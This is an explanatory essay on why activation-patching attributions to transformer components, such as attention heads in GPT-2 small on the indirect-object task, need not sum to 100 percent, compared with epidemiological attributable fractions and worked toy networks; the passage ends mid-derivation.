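# Why causal attributions to model components need not sum to the whole behavior

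## What does it mean to attribute a model's behavior to its components?

Component attribution methods measure how much each part of a neural network contributes to a behavior. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, and researchers mostly apply them to language models. Researchers alter one part of the model, record how much the output changes, then restore that part and move on to the next. Each part gets a score, often a percentage, and a typical finding is that "attention head X accounts for 40 percent of the behavior". Epidemiologists attribute cases of a disease to its causes in much the same way, and their percentages can add up to more than 100. The meaning of the 40 percent depends on what the parts are and how the researcher alters them.

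### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the list has 768 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through the stream, which does no computing itself.

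Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information from one token position to another. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, and copies a weighted mixture of what it finds there to the current position, so that a head at the end of a sentence can fetch a name from the beginning. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and passes the vector through a large set of simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers of 12 heads each, 144 heads in all, and 12 MLP layers. If x is the stream as it enters an attention layer and h₁ to h₁₂ are the heads, the stream leaves that layer as

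x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

and the MLP layer then adds an output that it computes from this new sum.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can alter on its own, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a learned feature. A learned feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that a separate training procedure has identified. The values a component produces on a given prompt are its activation.

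A model's components add their outputs together, so its final answer can be viewed as a total with one entry per component. These entries are not independent, because each later component computes its output from the sum so far. If a researcher changes the output of a head in layer 5, the input to every later layer changes, and the outputs of those layers may change too. The measured effect of altering one component therefore includes the effects of any resulting changes in later components.

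### The task and the behavior score

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between the logits of two tokens equals the difference between their log probabilities.

The standard example in this literature is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The model sees an unfinished sentence, such as "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to", and should continue with "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The paper traced the behavior to 26 attention heads that roughly follow this procedure. Some detect the repeated name. Others pass that information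 to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from the repeated name, and the "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

A researcher who wants to measure how well the model does this needs a single number, the behavior score. This is usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". For one prompt in *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, the logit of "Mary" is 18.09 and that of "John" is 15.35, so the score is 2.74. The model gives "Mary" a probability of 70 percent and "John" 4.5 percent. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean score of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of cases.

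Taking a difference narrows the measured behavior to the choice between the two names. Much of what the model does with such a sentence is unrelated to which name is correct, since it must also account for a person being likely to come next and for "the" or "them" being possible. A component that raises "Mary" and "John" equally does not change the score.

### One patching experiment in two directions

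Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run. The two runs use prompts that differ in one detail. In the notebook, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt changes "John gave" to "Mary gave". The right answer to the corrupted prompt is "John", but the score is still "Mary" minus "John". Averaged over eight such prompts, the score is +3.55 in the clean run and −3.55 in the corrupted run. These values are equal and opposite because the set contains every sentence in both versions. The difference between them, 7.10, is the quantity to explain.

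A researcher can now ask about one head, call it X, in two ways.

- **Noising.** Run the model on the clean prompt, but when the computation reaches X, overwrite its output with the output that X produced in the corrupted run. Let the later layers compute as usual and read the score. The noising effect is the score lost.
- **Denoising.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt and overwrite the output of X with the one from the clean run. The denoising effect is the score regained.

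Suppose, with invented numbers, that noising X lowers the score from 3.55 to 0.71, a loss of 2.84, while denoising X raises it from −3.55 to −1.42, a gain of 2.13. The two effects can differ because noising corrupts X in an otherwise clean run, while denoising restores X in a corrupted run. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda says that denoising tests which activations are sufficient to restore the clean answer, while noising tests which activations matter, and he considers sufficiency much stronger evidence. Noising is nevertheless the default way to measure the importance of components today, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses terms from causal mediation analysis, calling the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE).

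The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. The two prompts above are identical up to the second mention of a name, and in both the next word should be a name. A head that helps the model recognize this behaves the same way in both runs, so patching it changes little and its score will be near zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. Wang and colleagues used a larger contrast. Their corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice and no answer is correct.

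Older, simpler interventions do not need a paired prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gives noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the component's usual output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes only what varies between prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, and noising is the case where that input is the corrupted prompt. The choice of replacement value can change the scores.

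### From logits to percentages

A loss of 2.84 logits is hard to judge on its own, so researchers divide it by the clean-corrupted gap. For noising, the percentage is

100 × (clean score − patched score) / (clean score − corrupted score),

and for denoising the numerator becomes the patched score minus the corrupted score. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, always apply this division when they use the logit difference. On this scale 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 100 means that it moved the score across the full gap. In the invented example, head X scores 40 percent by noising and 30 percent by denoising.

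A denoising score can be above 100, which means the patched run did better than the clean run, or below 0, which means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong name. Wang and colleagues found negative contributions from two late heads of GPT-2 small. When they replaced what these heads send directly to the output, the logit difference went up, so the heads normally push the model away from the right answer.

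The percentage also depends on the denominator. Noising X lowers the score by 2.84 logits, which is 40 percent of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores but 80 percent of the clean score, because the corrupted score is well below zero. "The behavior falls by 40 percent" is shorthand for "the score falls by 40 percent of the distance to the corrupted run".

### Two readings of "40 percent"

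The sentence "head X accounts for 40 percent of the behavior" now has two possible meanings.

On the counterfactual reading, "head X accounts for 40 percent of the behavior" means that replacing X's value in a clean run with its corrupted value, and letting the rest of the run proceed, lowered the score by 40 percent of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. This result applies to X in that clean run and doesn't imply anything about the score of any other head.

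On the share reading, 40 percent of the behavior belongs to X and 60 percent is left for everything else. The shares add up like expenses in a household budget. If rent takes 40 percent and food takes 25, then 35 percent remains for other expenses, and giving up both would save 65. X's score therefore limits the other scores. Two heads at 40 percent each would leave 20 percent for the remaining 142 heads and the MLP layers, unless some of those scores are negative. A researcher who has found components worth 90 percent could reasonably stop looking.

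Both readings are correct for a budget, which may be why they are so easy to confuse. The usual verbs ("accounts for", "explains", "is responsible for") fit either reading. Dividing by the full gap adds to the confusion because it expresses every effect as a fraction of the same whole, although the division only changes the unit.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examines how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, evaluates ladders. A ladder is a long forcing sequence that normally ends in a capture, but it fails if the defender has a stone, called a ladder breaker, somewhere along its path. Du built 50 pairs of boards, with and without a breaker, and measured the log probability that the network gives to the move that continues the ladder. This was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one. Du then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the runs on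 the boards without one, and expressed each resulting change as a percentage of the gap between the two scores. Patching channel 118, one of the network's 256 channels, in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 percent. The next largest effect was 15.7 percent, for channel 244. Du does not add these percentages. They are effects of separate patches and need not be shares of a whole, so they don't imply that the other 254 channels account for the remaining 4.4 percent.

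In describing the method, however, Du wrote that 100 percent would mean "that the patch is responsible for the whole effect". A reader on the forum where the study appeared objected that other activations could still matter when one patch scored 100 percent. The objection is sound, but the reason given for it treats the scores as shares of a fixed total. The commenter wrote that with a complete set of disjoint patches, "the sum of their effects according to this ...", and that some effects might be negative, in which case the positive ones would total more than 100 percent. On this reasoning, a second activation could matter after the first had scored 100 percent only if some effects were negative.

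This expectation comes from the case where a researcher patches every part of the network at once. The output then becomes that of the other run, so the effect is 100 percent by construction. The commenter's sum instead adds up the effects from many separate experiments, in each of which all parts but one keep their original values or recompute from them. The percentage formula scores a single patched run, and nothing in it makes the scores of separate runs sum to 100 percent.

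Comparing the two quantities requires a notation for patching several components together. Let S be any set of components. The coalition value v(S) is the behavior score on the clean prompt when every component outside S is set to its corrupted value. The components in S still run, but their inputs may differ from those in the clean run. Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads with a quantity of this kind, mean-ablating the heads outside the set. If N is the set of all components, v(N) is the clean score, and v(none) is the score when every component has its corrupted value. v(none) equals the corrupted score if N covers every route from the prompt to the output, but it need not if N contains only the attention heads, because the token vectors and the MLP layers still carry information from the clean prompt.

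In this notation the noising effect of component i is v(N) − v(N without i). The denoising effect is not simply v(i alone) − v(none), because denoising gives the component the output that it had computed in fully clean surroundings. The commenter's expectation, stated for noising, is that

the sum over all i of [v(N) − v(N without i)] = v(N) − v(none).

The share reading requires more than a total of 100 percent, which could arise by accident if excesses in some places offset shortfalls in others. For 40 percent to belong to X the way rent belongs to a budget, the effect of altering any group of components must equal the sum of the effects of altering each member alone. This property is called additivity. A patching experiment on a single head establishes the counterfactual reading but doesn't test additivity, so we still need to know when, and in which models, the counterfactual reading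 justifies the share reading.

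## How can the causes of a disease add up to more than 100 percent?

The epidemiological counterpart of noising is to estimate how many cases of a disease would have occurred if one exposure had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. An exposure can be a habit, a chemical at work, a gene or anything else that may change the risk of disease. The share of cases that would not have occurred without it is its attributable fraction. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives the formula as

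[P(D) − P(D | unexposed)] / P(D),

where P(D) is the probability that a member of the population develops the disease over some period, and P(D | unexposed) is the same probability for people without the exposure. The fraction measures an effect only if the exposure is the reason why the two risks differ. Even when this condition holds, the fractions for several exposures often total more than 100 percent. A model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published in 1976 explains how.

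### Causes as slices of a pie

Rothman's model attributes each case of a disease to a sufficient cause, which is a minimal set of conditions and events that together inevitably produce the disease. Epidemiologists draw a sufficient cause as a pie, and each slice is a component cause. "Minimal" means that if any one component is missing, the others do not produce the disease.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate the idea with a broken hip. A head injury permanently disturbs someone's balance. Many years later, this person walks along an icy path in a strong wind, with no handrail, and falls and breaks a hip. Suppose each condition was necessary for the fall. Then the person would not have broken the hip if either the path had been dry or their balance had been good. The ice and the head injury both caused the fracture, although decades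 may separate them, and attributing the fracture to one does not reduce the share attributable to the other.

The picture of a pie can mislead because component causes, unlike slices of a real pie, have no sizes that add up to the whole. The case would not occur if any one of them were missing.

Most diseases have several causal pies, and one component can belong to more than one of them. *Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) gives the example of a heart attack. In a younger woman the pie may contain smoking and oral contraceptives, and in an older man diabetes and high blood pressure. Most known causes are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. Not every smoker has a heart attack, and some people who never smoked do. Removing smoking still disables every pie that contains it, even if the other components are unknown.

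### Two exposures and twelve cases

Rothman and Greenland apply the model to invented rates of head and neck cancer, measured in cases per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year). They assume the differences between the rates are entirely causal.

| | No alcohol | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonsmokers** | 1 | 3 |
| **Smokers** | 4 | 12 |

The people who both smoke and drink have 12 cases. Without smoking they would have had 3, so 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 percent, are attributable to smoking. Without alcohol they would have had 4, so 8 cases, or 67 percent, are attributable to alcohol. The two fractions add up to 142 percent.

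We can find the source of the excess by subtraction. Of the 12 cases, 1 would occur without either exposure. Alcohol alone raises the rate from 1 to 3, so 2 cases have pies that contain alcohol but not smoking. Smoking alone raises it from 1 to 4, so 3 cases have pies that contain smoking but not alcohol. The remaining 6 cases occur only in people with both exposures, so their pies contain both.

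| Exposures in the pie | Cases | Prevented by removing smoking | Prevented by removing alcohol | Prevented by removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alcohol only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Smoking only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **12** | **9** | **8** | **11** |

Removing either exposure would prevent the 6 joint cases, so they count towards both smoking and alcohol. Removing both exposures would prevent 9 + 8 − 6 = 11 cases, or 92 percent, because the joint cases then count only once.

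The sum of 142 percent means that the average case needed 1.42 of the two exposures. Five of the 12 cases needed one exposure, six needed both and one needed neither, which gives (5 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 12 = 1.42. The attributable fractions of any set of exposures add up to the average number of those exposures that a case needed. If every case of a disease needed the same five exposures, each exposure would have an attributable fraction of 100 percent and the total would be 500 percent. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum has no upper limit. Without the six cases that needed both exposures, the example would have only six cases, and the attributable fractions would be 50 percent for smoking and 33 percent for alcohol. These add up to 83 percent, the share of cases that removing both exposures would prevent.

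Splitting the cases this way requires assumptions about individuals, which *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) spells out for a similar example. Of 35 lung cancers per 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, the paper assigns 1 to neither exposure, 9 to smoking only, 4 to asbestos only and 21 to the two together. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases (86 percent), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71 percent). The split assumes that neither exposure ever protects anyone or blocks the effect of the other.

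The second assumption excludes people for whom either exposure would have been enough. Suppose that one of the 12 people with head and neck cancer was such a person. The same four rates would then imply 1 case from alcohol only, 2 from smoking only and 7 that needed both. Removing smoking would still prevent 9 cases and removing alcohol 8, so the attributable fractions don't depend on the assumption. But the count of 6 cases that needed both exposures does depend on it, because 6 is the number that needed both minus the number for which either was enough.

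These two kinds of case can cancel each other out completely. Pearce and Greenland describe a population of two people, one of whom falls ill if exposed to either factor, while the other falls ill only if exposed to both. Each factor alone produces one case, and both together produce two. The separate effects add up to the combined effect even though the second person's illness depended on the combination, so a sum of 100 percent is weak evidence that causes act separately.

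### Removing causes in sequence

Suppose that a campaign persuades everyone in the group of smokers and drinkers to give up smoking, and that a later campaign persuades them to give up drinking. (The calculation treats people who give up an exposure as if they had never had it.) The first campaign lowers the rate from 12 to 3, preventing 9 cases, and the second lowers it from 3 to 1, preventing 2. Drinking contributed to 8 of the original cases, but 6 of those also required smoking, so the first campaign had already prevented them. If the campaigns come in the opposite order, ending drinking prevents 8 cases and ending smoking prevents 3, for the same total of 11.

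Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define this kind of effect for any number of exposures. If the set S of exposures is already gone, the sequential attributable fraction of a further exposure j is

[P(D with S removed) − P(D with S and j removed)] / P(D).

Each step starts from the risk at which the previous one ended, so the intermediate risks cancel when the steps are added. Whatever the order, the sum is the fraction of cases that removing all the exposures would prevent. The ordinary attributable fraction is the special case in which S is empty. Rowe, Powell and Flanders pointed out in 2004 that each ordinary fraction is calculated as if its own factor were removed first. Only one factor can come first, so the sum of 9 and 8 does not describe any sequence of campaigns. Each number is correct for a separate campaign that starts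 from the same population.

The size of an effect thus depends on which other causes are present. Smoking adds 9 cases per 100,000 person-years among drinkers and 3 among people who don't drink. Its biology could be identical in the two groups, but they differ in how often the other causes it needs to produce disease are present. For this reason, Rothman and Greenland regard the strength of a cause as a fact about a population at a particular time.

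Exposures can also cause one another. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of diet, which affects the risk of stroke partly through blood pressure. If a population eats better, fewer people have strokes and fewer have high blood pressure, so a later campaign against high blood pressure prevents fewer strokes than it otherwise would have. When a poor diet raises someone's blood pressure and the high blood pressure leads to a stroke, the stroke is attributable to both.

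### Ten causes of stroke

The INTERSTROKE study shows how large the overlap can be in real data. Between 2007 and 2015, its investigators recruited 13,447 patients with a first stroke and 13,472 people without one, in 32 countries. They compared the two groups' exposures and estimated an attributable fraction for each of ten risk factors.

| Risk factor | Attributable fraction (percent) |
|---|---|
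| High blood pressure | 47.9 |
| Lack of regular physical activity | 35.8 |
| Blood lipids (ratio of two proteins that carry fat) | 26.8 |
| Poor diet | 23.2 |
| High waist-to-hip ratio | 18.6 |
| Psychosocial factors, such as stress | 17.4 |
| Current smoking | 12.4 |
| Heart conditions | 9.1 |
| Alcohol | 5.8 |
| Diabetes | 3.9 |
| **Sum of the ten** | **200.9** |
| **All ten removed together** | **90.7** |

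Without the psychosocial factors, the nine remaining fractions still add up to 183.5 percent. If we read the total of 200.9 percent as we did in the smoking and alcohol example, strokes depended on about two of the ten factors on average.

According to the table, removing all ten factors would prevent 90.7 percent of strokes, so 9.3 percent would still occur. But the 47.9 percent for high blood pressure does not limit all other causes together to the remaining 52.1 percent, because the fractions for inactivity and blood lipids alone add up to 62.6 percent.

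These are estimates from observational data, and some of the removals are hard to picture. Removing "poor diet", for example, means everyone eats as well as the third of participants with the healthiest diets. When Ferguson and colleagues reanalyzed the study's ischemic strokes (those due to a blocked blood vessel), they estimated that removing all ten factors would prevent 88.6 percent of them. They warned that their assumptions about which factors cause which were at best a rough approximation. For instance, people may drink less because a doctor has found a heart condition, which would distort the estimate for alcohol. Such errors could change any of the figures, but the overlap would remain as long as strokes have several causes each.

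### "No room left" for another cause

People who expect the causes of a disease to total 100 percent can wrongly use the known causes to argue against a new one, as a dispute about workplace cancer shows. In September 1978, Bridbord, Decoufle and colleagues from three US government health institutes argued in *Estimates of the Fraction of Cancer in the United States* that occupational exposures would account for at least 20 percent of cancers in the near future. Earlier estimates were mostly between 1 and 5 percent, though a few were as high as 15.

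Rothman and Greenland describe one reply to the proposal that as much as 40 percent of cancer is attributable to occupational causes. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40 percent was left for occupational causes. This would follow only if each case had a single cause. In the table of head and neck cancers, 75 percent of cases are attributable to smoking, so by the same reasoning alcohol could account for no more than 25 percent, but the correct figure is 67 percent.

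In the paper itself, Bridbord and colleagues identified the mistake as the fallacy of "one effect - one cause" explanations. They asked whether a mouth cancer in someone who both drinks and smokes should be attributed to the drinking or the smoking, and noted that correct percentages for the main environmental causes would total well over 100. One estimate they criticized excluded lung cancer as "largely or totally" non-occupational because smoking causes 90 percent of it. They replied that most lung cancers attributable to asbestos are probably also attributable to smoking.

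The high estimate could still be wrong even though the critics' argument fails. Its accuracy depends on how many workers were exposed to which substances and how much those substances raised their risk. For both, the 1978 paper relied on projections that it described as crude.

Levine describes a similar inference about breast cancer, where the main known risk factors have a joint attributable fraction of about 25 percent. Some researchers concluded that known causes have nothing to do with the other 75 percent. But the fraction counts only the cases that removing those factors would prevent, and is a poor measure of how well anyone understands the rest. Levine adds that a large fraction can be equally uninformative, since being over 15, if counted as a risk factor, has an attributable fraction of 100 percent.

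### Fully genetic and fully environmental

Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks (lower legs) when they eat yellow corn. A bird needs both the right genes and the right feed to develop the trait. Rothman and Greenland imagine one farmer who keeps several strains and gives them all yellow corn. Only one strain develops yellow shanks, so this farmer regards the trait as genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others. This farmer sees yellow shanks only in the birds that ate yellow corn, and so attributes the trait to diet.

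Both farmers have correctly identified what makes their own birds differ, but neither has measured how much of the yellow color comes from genes, because no such amount exists. Every bird with yellow shanks needed both the genes and the corn to have them, so each cause has an attributable fraction of 100 percent.

The human disease phenylketonuria has the same structure. People with certain gene variants cannot properly process phenylalanine, a component of protein, and a normal diet leaves them with intellectual disability. Pearce and Vandenbroucke point out that nearly everyone eats enough phenylalanine for this to happen, while few people have the variants. Almost all the variation in who gets the disease is therefore genetic. Yet a special diet prevents the disease, even though a study of who falls ill would not have revealed diet as a cause.

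### How the mistake persisted

In *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, Krieger (2017) traces refutations of the assumption that causes must add up to 100 percent back to the 1930s. In 1933 the biologist Lancelot Hogben imagined a city under a long siege, in which a million children are stunted for lack of vitamins while a biochemist's four children, who have a private supply, grow normally. Differences in diet explain far less than 1 percent of the variance in the children's weight, because almost all of them have the same bad diet. A statistician might conclude that better food would do little good, but it would help nearly every child in the city. Hogben put his doubts to R. A. Fisher, who had developed the statistical methods for dividing up variance. Fisher replied that interactions between heredity and environment rarely mattered in practice, and that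 many disappear when one measures the trait on a more suitable scale.

The best-known example is Doll and Peto's 1981 survey of the causes of cancer. They wrote that because causes interact, there can be no "neat balance sheet" adding up to 100 percent. Yet the best estimates in their table, from tobacco to infection, total 97 percent. They said they would ignore the anomaly and hoped nobody would add the figures together, but many readers did. When Peto published nearly the same table in 1985, he added a total of "200 or more" and a note that the existing figures came to about 100 only by coincidence.

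Later examples are harder to excuse. In 2015 Tomasetti and Vogelstein reported a correlation of 0.81 between the number of stem cell divisions in a tissue and its lifetime risk of cancer. They squared this to get 65 percent, attributed that share of the variation to chance mutations, and left only a third for environment and heredity. Weinberg and Zaykin replied that if a new carcinogen doubled the rate of all 31 cancers in the analysis, half of all cases would be attributable to it, yet the correlation would not change. The US project County Health Rankings divides the determinants of health into social and economic factors (40 percent), health behaviors (30 percent), clinical care (20 percent) and physical environment (10 percent). In a study meant to support these weights, the four groups together explained an average of 54 percent of the variation between counties within a state.

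Krieger argues that the error persists because of an old habit of treating nature and nurture as competing causes. That explanation fits the disputes about heredity better than it fits Doll and Peto, who knew about the problem but apparently found a table of single figures too useful to give up. She also overstates the rule when she writes that the fractions for separate causes must exceed 100 percent. A short list of causes can have any total, including 97 percent, because it leaves out other causes of the same cases. The total must exceed 100 percent only if the average case needs more than one of the listed causes.

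### The case for shares

Not all epidemiologists accept these sums. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, a guide to the method, describes the matter as still under debate. Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, write that a total above 100 percent "makes no sense" and that the index needs repair. They have in mind practical users, such as a health authority comparing programs that remove different exposures, or a court deciding how much of a plaintiff's illness to attribute to one defendant. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, a 2023 paper, also treats the excess as a problem to prevent, and assigns percentages to classes of pies so that they total 100. In the smoking and alcohol example, the classes are the four rows of the second table, with 1, 2, 3 and 6 cases. This total is unobjectionable because every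 case falls into one class, but half of the cases are still in a class that belongs to both exposures.

If the health authority can afford only one program, the ordinary fraction is the right number to use. Ending smoking would prevent 9 of the 12 cases, and lowering smoking's share to account for alcohol would understate that benefit. An authority that plans to run both programs needs the joint figure of 11 cases, and also the sequential fractions if it wants to know what the second program would add.

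A court has a stronger reason to want the shares adjusted so that they add up to 100 percent. If a tobacco company paid 75 percent of the damages and a distiller paid 67 percent, the plaintiffs would receive more than they had lost, so someone has to divide the 6 joint cases between the two companies. Chen and Lee propose a rule for a related situation, in which an exposure and a second factor with a separate origin act together to cause the disease. They assign half to the exposure because nothing further is known. A court could defend an equal split as fair, or it could charge the company that hid the danger more. The four cancer rates would be the same either way, so they can't be used to determine which division is right.

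## Why do the effects of patching single components fail to add up?

A patching experiment counts effects the way an attributable fraction counts cases. Noising a component measures how much of the score depends on it, so any part that depends on two components counts towards both. The patterns that epidemiologists found in disease also occur in neural networks, and networks with only two components are small enough to work out by hand.

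### Five networks with two components

Let A and B be components with outputs a and b. Both outputs and the score y are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so every effect can be read as a percentage of the gap in y between the two runs. The entries give the effect of A, the effect of B, and their sum, in that order.

| Network | Score | Noising effects | Denoising effects |
|---|---|---|---|
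| Both needed (AND) | y = ab | 100 + 100 = 200 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Either enough (OR) | y = a + b − ab | 0 + 0 = 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Chain (A feeds B) | b = a, y = b | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Plain sum | y = 0.5a + 0.5b | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Cancellation | y = 1.5a − 0.5b | 150 − 50 = 100 | 150 − 50 = 100 |

The AND network corresponds to the cancers that needed both smoking and alcohol. In a clean run, corrupting either component makes the product 0, so each has a noising effect of 100 percent. In a corrupted run, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still 0. In the OR network, corrupting one component has no effect while the other still works, but restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the whole score.

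Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give this reading of the two directions in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They conclude that noising is better for searching AND structures and denoising for OR structures, because each finds all the members of its structure in one pass. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the plain sum as a third basic structure, which both directions detect in full.

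Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects the OR network to an old problem in philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Something similar could happen in a network if either of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum, because the second push then adds little. But Mueller notes that when several causes in a network share an effect, they are often additive, so each makes a measurable difference. He adds that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model.

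In the cancellation network, A alone scores 150 percent and B alone scores −50 percent, with no overlap counted twice. Altering both changes the score by 100 percent, exactly the sum of the separate effects. B resembles the two late heads of GPT-2 small that push the model away from the right name. The commenter on the Go study allowed only for this kind of excess, in which a negative score offsets a positive one. Positive scores that total more than 100 percent therefore do not establish that components depend on one another, because negative scores elsewhere may bring the full total back to 100 percent.

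Chen and colleagues looked for AND, OR and sum structures in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They patched edges, the connections that each carry one component's output to one later component. They labeled an edge AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and part of a sum if they found it by both. They then removed one or two edges into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, and removing two sum edges had much more effect than removing one. The OR result partly follows from the labels, since those edges were the ones not found by noising, but the labels didn't determine the effect of removing a second AND edge. The AND edges mostly came from heads with different functions, and the OR edges almost always came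 from heads with the same function.

### Chains count twice even in a linear network

Effects can fail to add up even when every step is linear. In the chain, B copies A and the score copies B, yet the effects total 200 percent in both directions. A chain of ten such components would total 1,000 percent.

In a linear network, every component's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, possibly plus a constant. The difference between the clean and corrupted prompts then reaches the score along separate paths, and the gap in score is the sum of their contributions. Noising a component removes the contribution of every path that runs through it, and denoising restores the same contributions, so the two effects are equal. But a path that runs through three components counts toward the effect of each one, so the effects of single components need not sum to the gap.

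In a simple example, a residual stream starts at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Component A reads the stream and adds the value it reads. Component B then reads the new sum and adds half of it. The score is the final value of the stream, which goes from 1 to 2 to 3 in the clean run.

| Path to the score | Carries | Lost by noising A | Lost by noising B | Lost by noising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
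| Straight along the stream | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Through A only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Through B only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Through A, then B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **3** | **1.5** | **1** | **2** |

A scores 50 percent of the gap and B scores 33 percent, which add up to 83 percent. Noising both lowers the score by only 67 percent of the gap, because the sum counts the path through A and then B twice. The sum is below 100 percent only because a third of the score bypasses both components, so a sum below 100 percent can still include double counting.

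Medical researchers encounter the same problem when they study mediators, which are intermediate causes between an exposure and an outcome. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, a paper on using inherited gene variants as natural experiments, reports a simulation with three mediators, one of which causes another. Adding up effects estimated one mediator at a time counts part of the effect twice. When no mediator causes another, the sum matches the estimate for all of them together.

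Within one attention layer this problem cannot arise. The 12 heads of a layer in GPT-2 small all read the same stream and none reads another's output, so no path runs through two of them. Suppose everything after the layer is linear. The score is then

y = c + w · (x + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂),

where x is the stream entering the layer, h₁ to h₁₂ are the outputs of the heads, and c and w are constants (w is a vector of weights). Replacing hᵢ with its corrupted value hᵢ′ lowers the score by w · (hᵢ − hᵢ′), whatever the other heads do. The effects of the 12 heads therefore add up to the effect of noising the whole layer, though not usually to the full gap, because x still carries clean information past it. The heads themselves can be as nonlinear as they like, since the experiment overwrites their outputs. Only the later computation has to be linear.

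The argument does not extend to a head and the MLP layer that follows it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares two ways of calculating the effect of removing a head. The first keeps the MLP's original output, as if the two components were independent. The second recomputes the MLP's output from the altered residual stream, as the real model does. The difference between the two results is the interaction between the head and the MLP, which the first method sets to zero.

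Chains can also make an effect look too small. Mueller retells the philosopher Ned Hall's story of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depended on ducking, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. The boulder affects his survival along two paths that cancel, since it endangers him directly but also makes him duck. Likewise, an early component with two such paths can have an effect near zero even when a later component that depends on it has a large effect.

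Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" combines a chain with an AND. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising patches activations from the corrupted run into the clean run. Doing this to any one of the four parts (either word's input vector, the head or the neuron) destroys the behavior, so if each loss is complete, the four effects total 400 percent. Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run. Only the neuron restores the behavior this way, because its clean output already reflects the clean outputs of the other three parts. The denoising effects therefore total 100 percent, even though the behavior needs all four parts.

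### Counting joint terms

The same bookkeeping works for any network, linear or not, if we split the score into joint terms. The joint term m(T) is the part of the score that appears only when all members of the set T are present. For two components,

m(none) = v(none)

m(A) = v(A) − v(none)

m(A,B) = v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

The last line is also called the interaction contrast. It is positive when two components are needed together and negative when either can replace the other. For a larger set T, m(T) is what remains of v(T) after subtracting the joint terms of all smaller subsets of T. So v(S) is the sum of m(T) over every subset T of S, including the empty set.

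The cancer rates from the previous section fit this scheme if v is the number of cases with a given set of exposures. The joint terms are then 1, 2, 3 and 6, as in the table of pies.

The general result takes three steps.

1. The full score v(N) contains every joint term. Noising component i removes i from the set, so v(N without i) contains only the joint terms that don't involve i.
2. Subtracting one from the other gives the noising effect of i, which is the sum of m(T) over all sets T that contain i.
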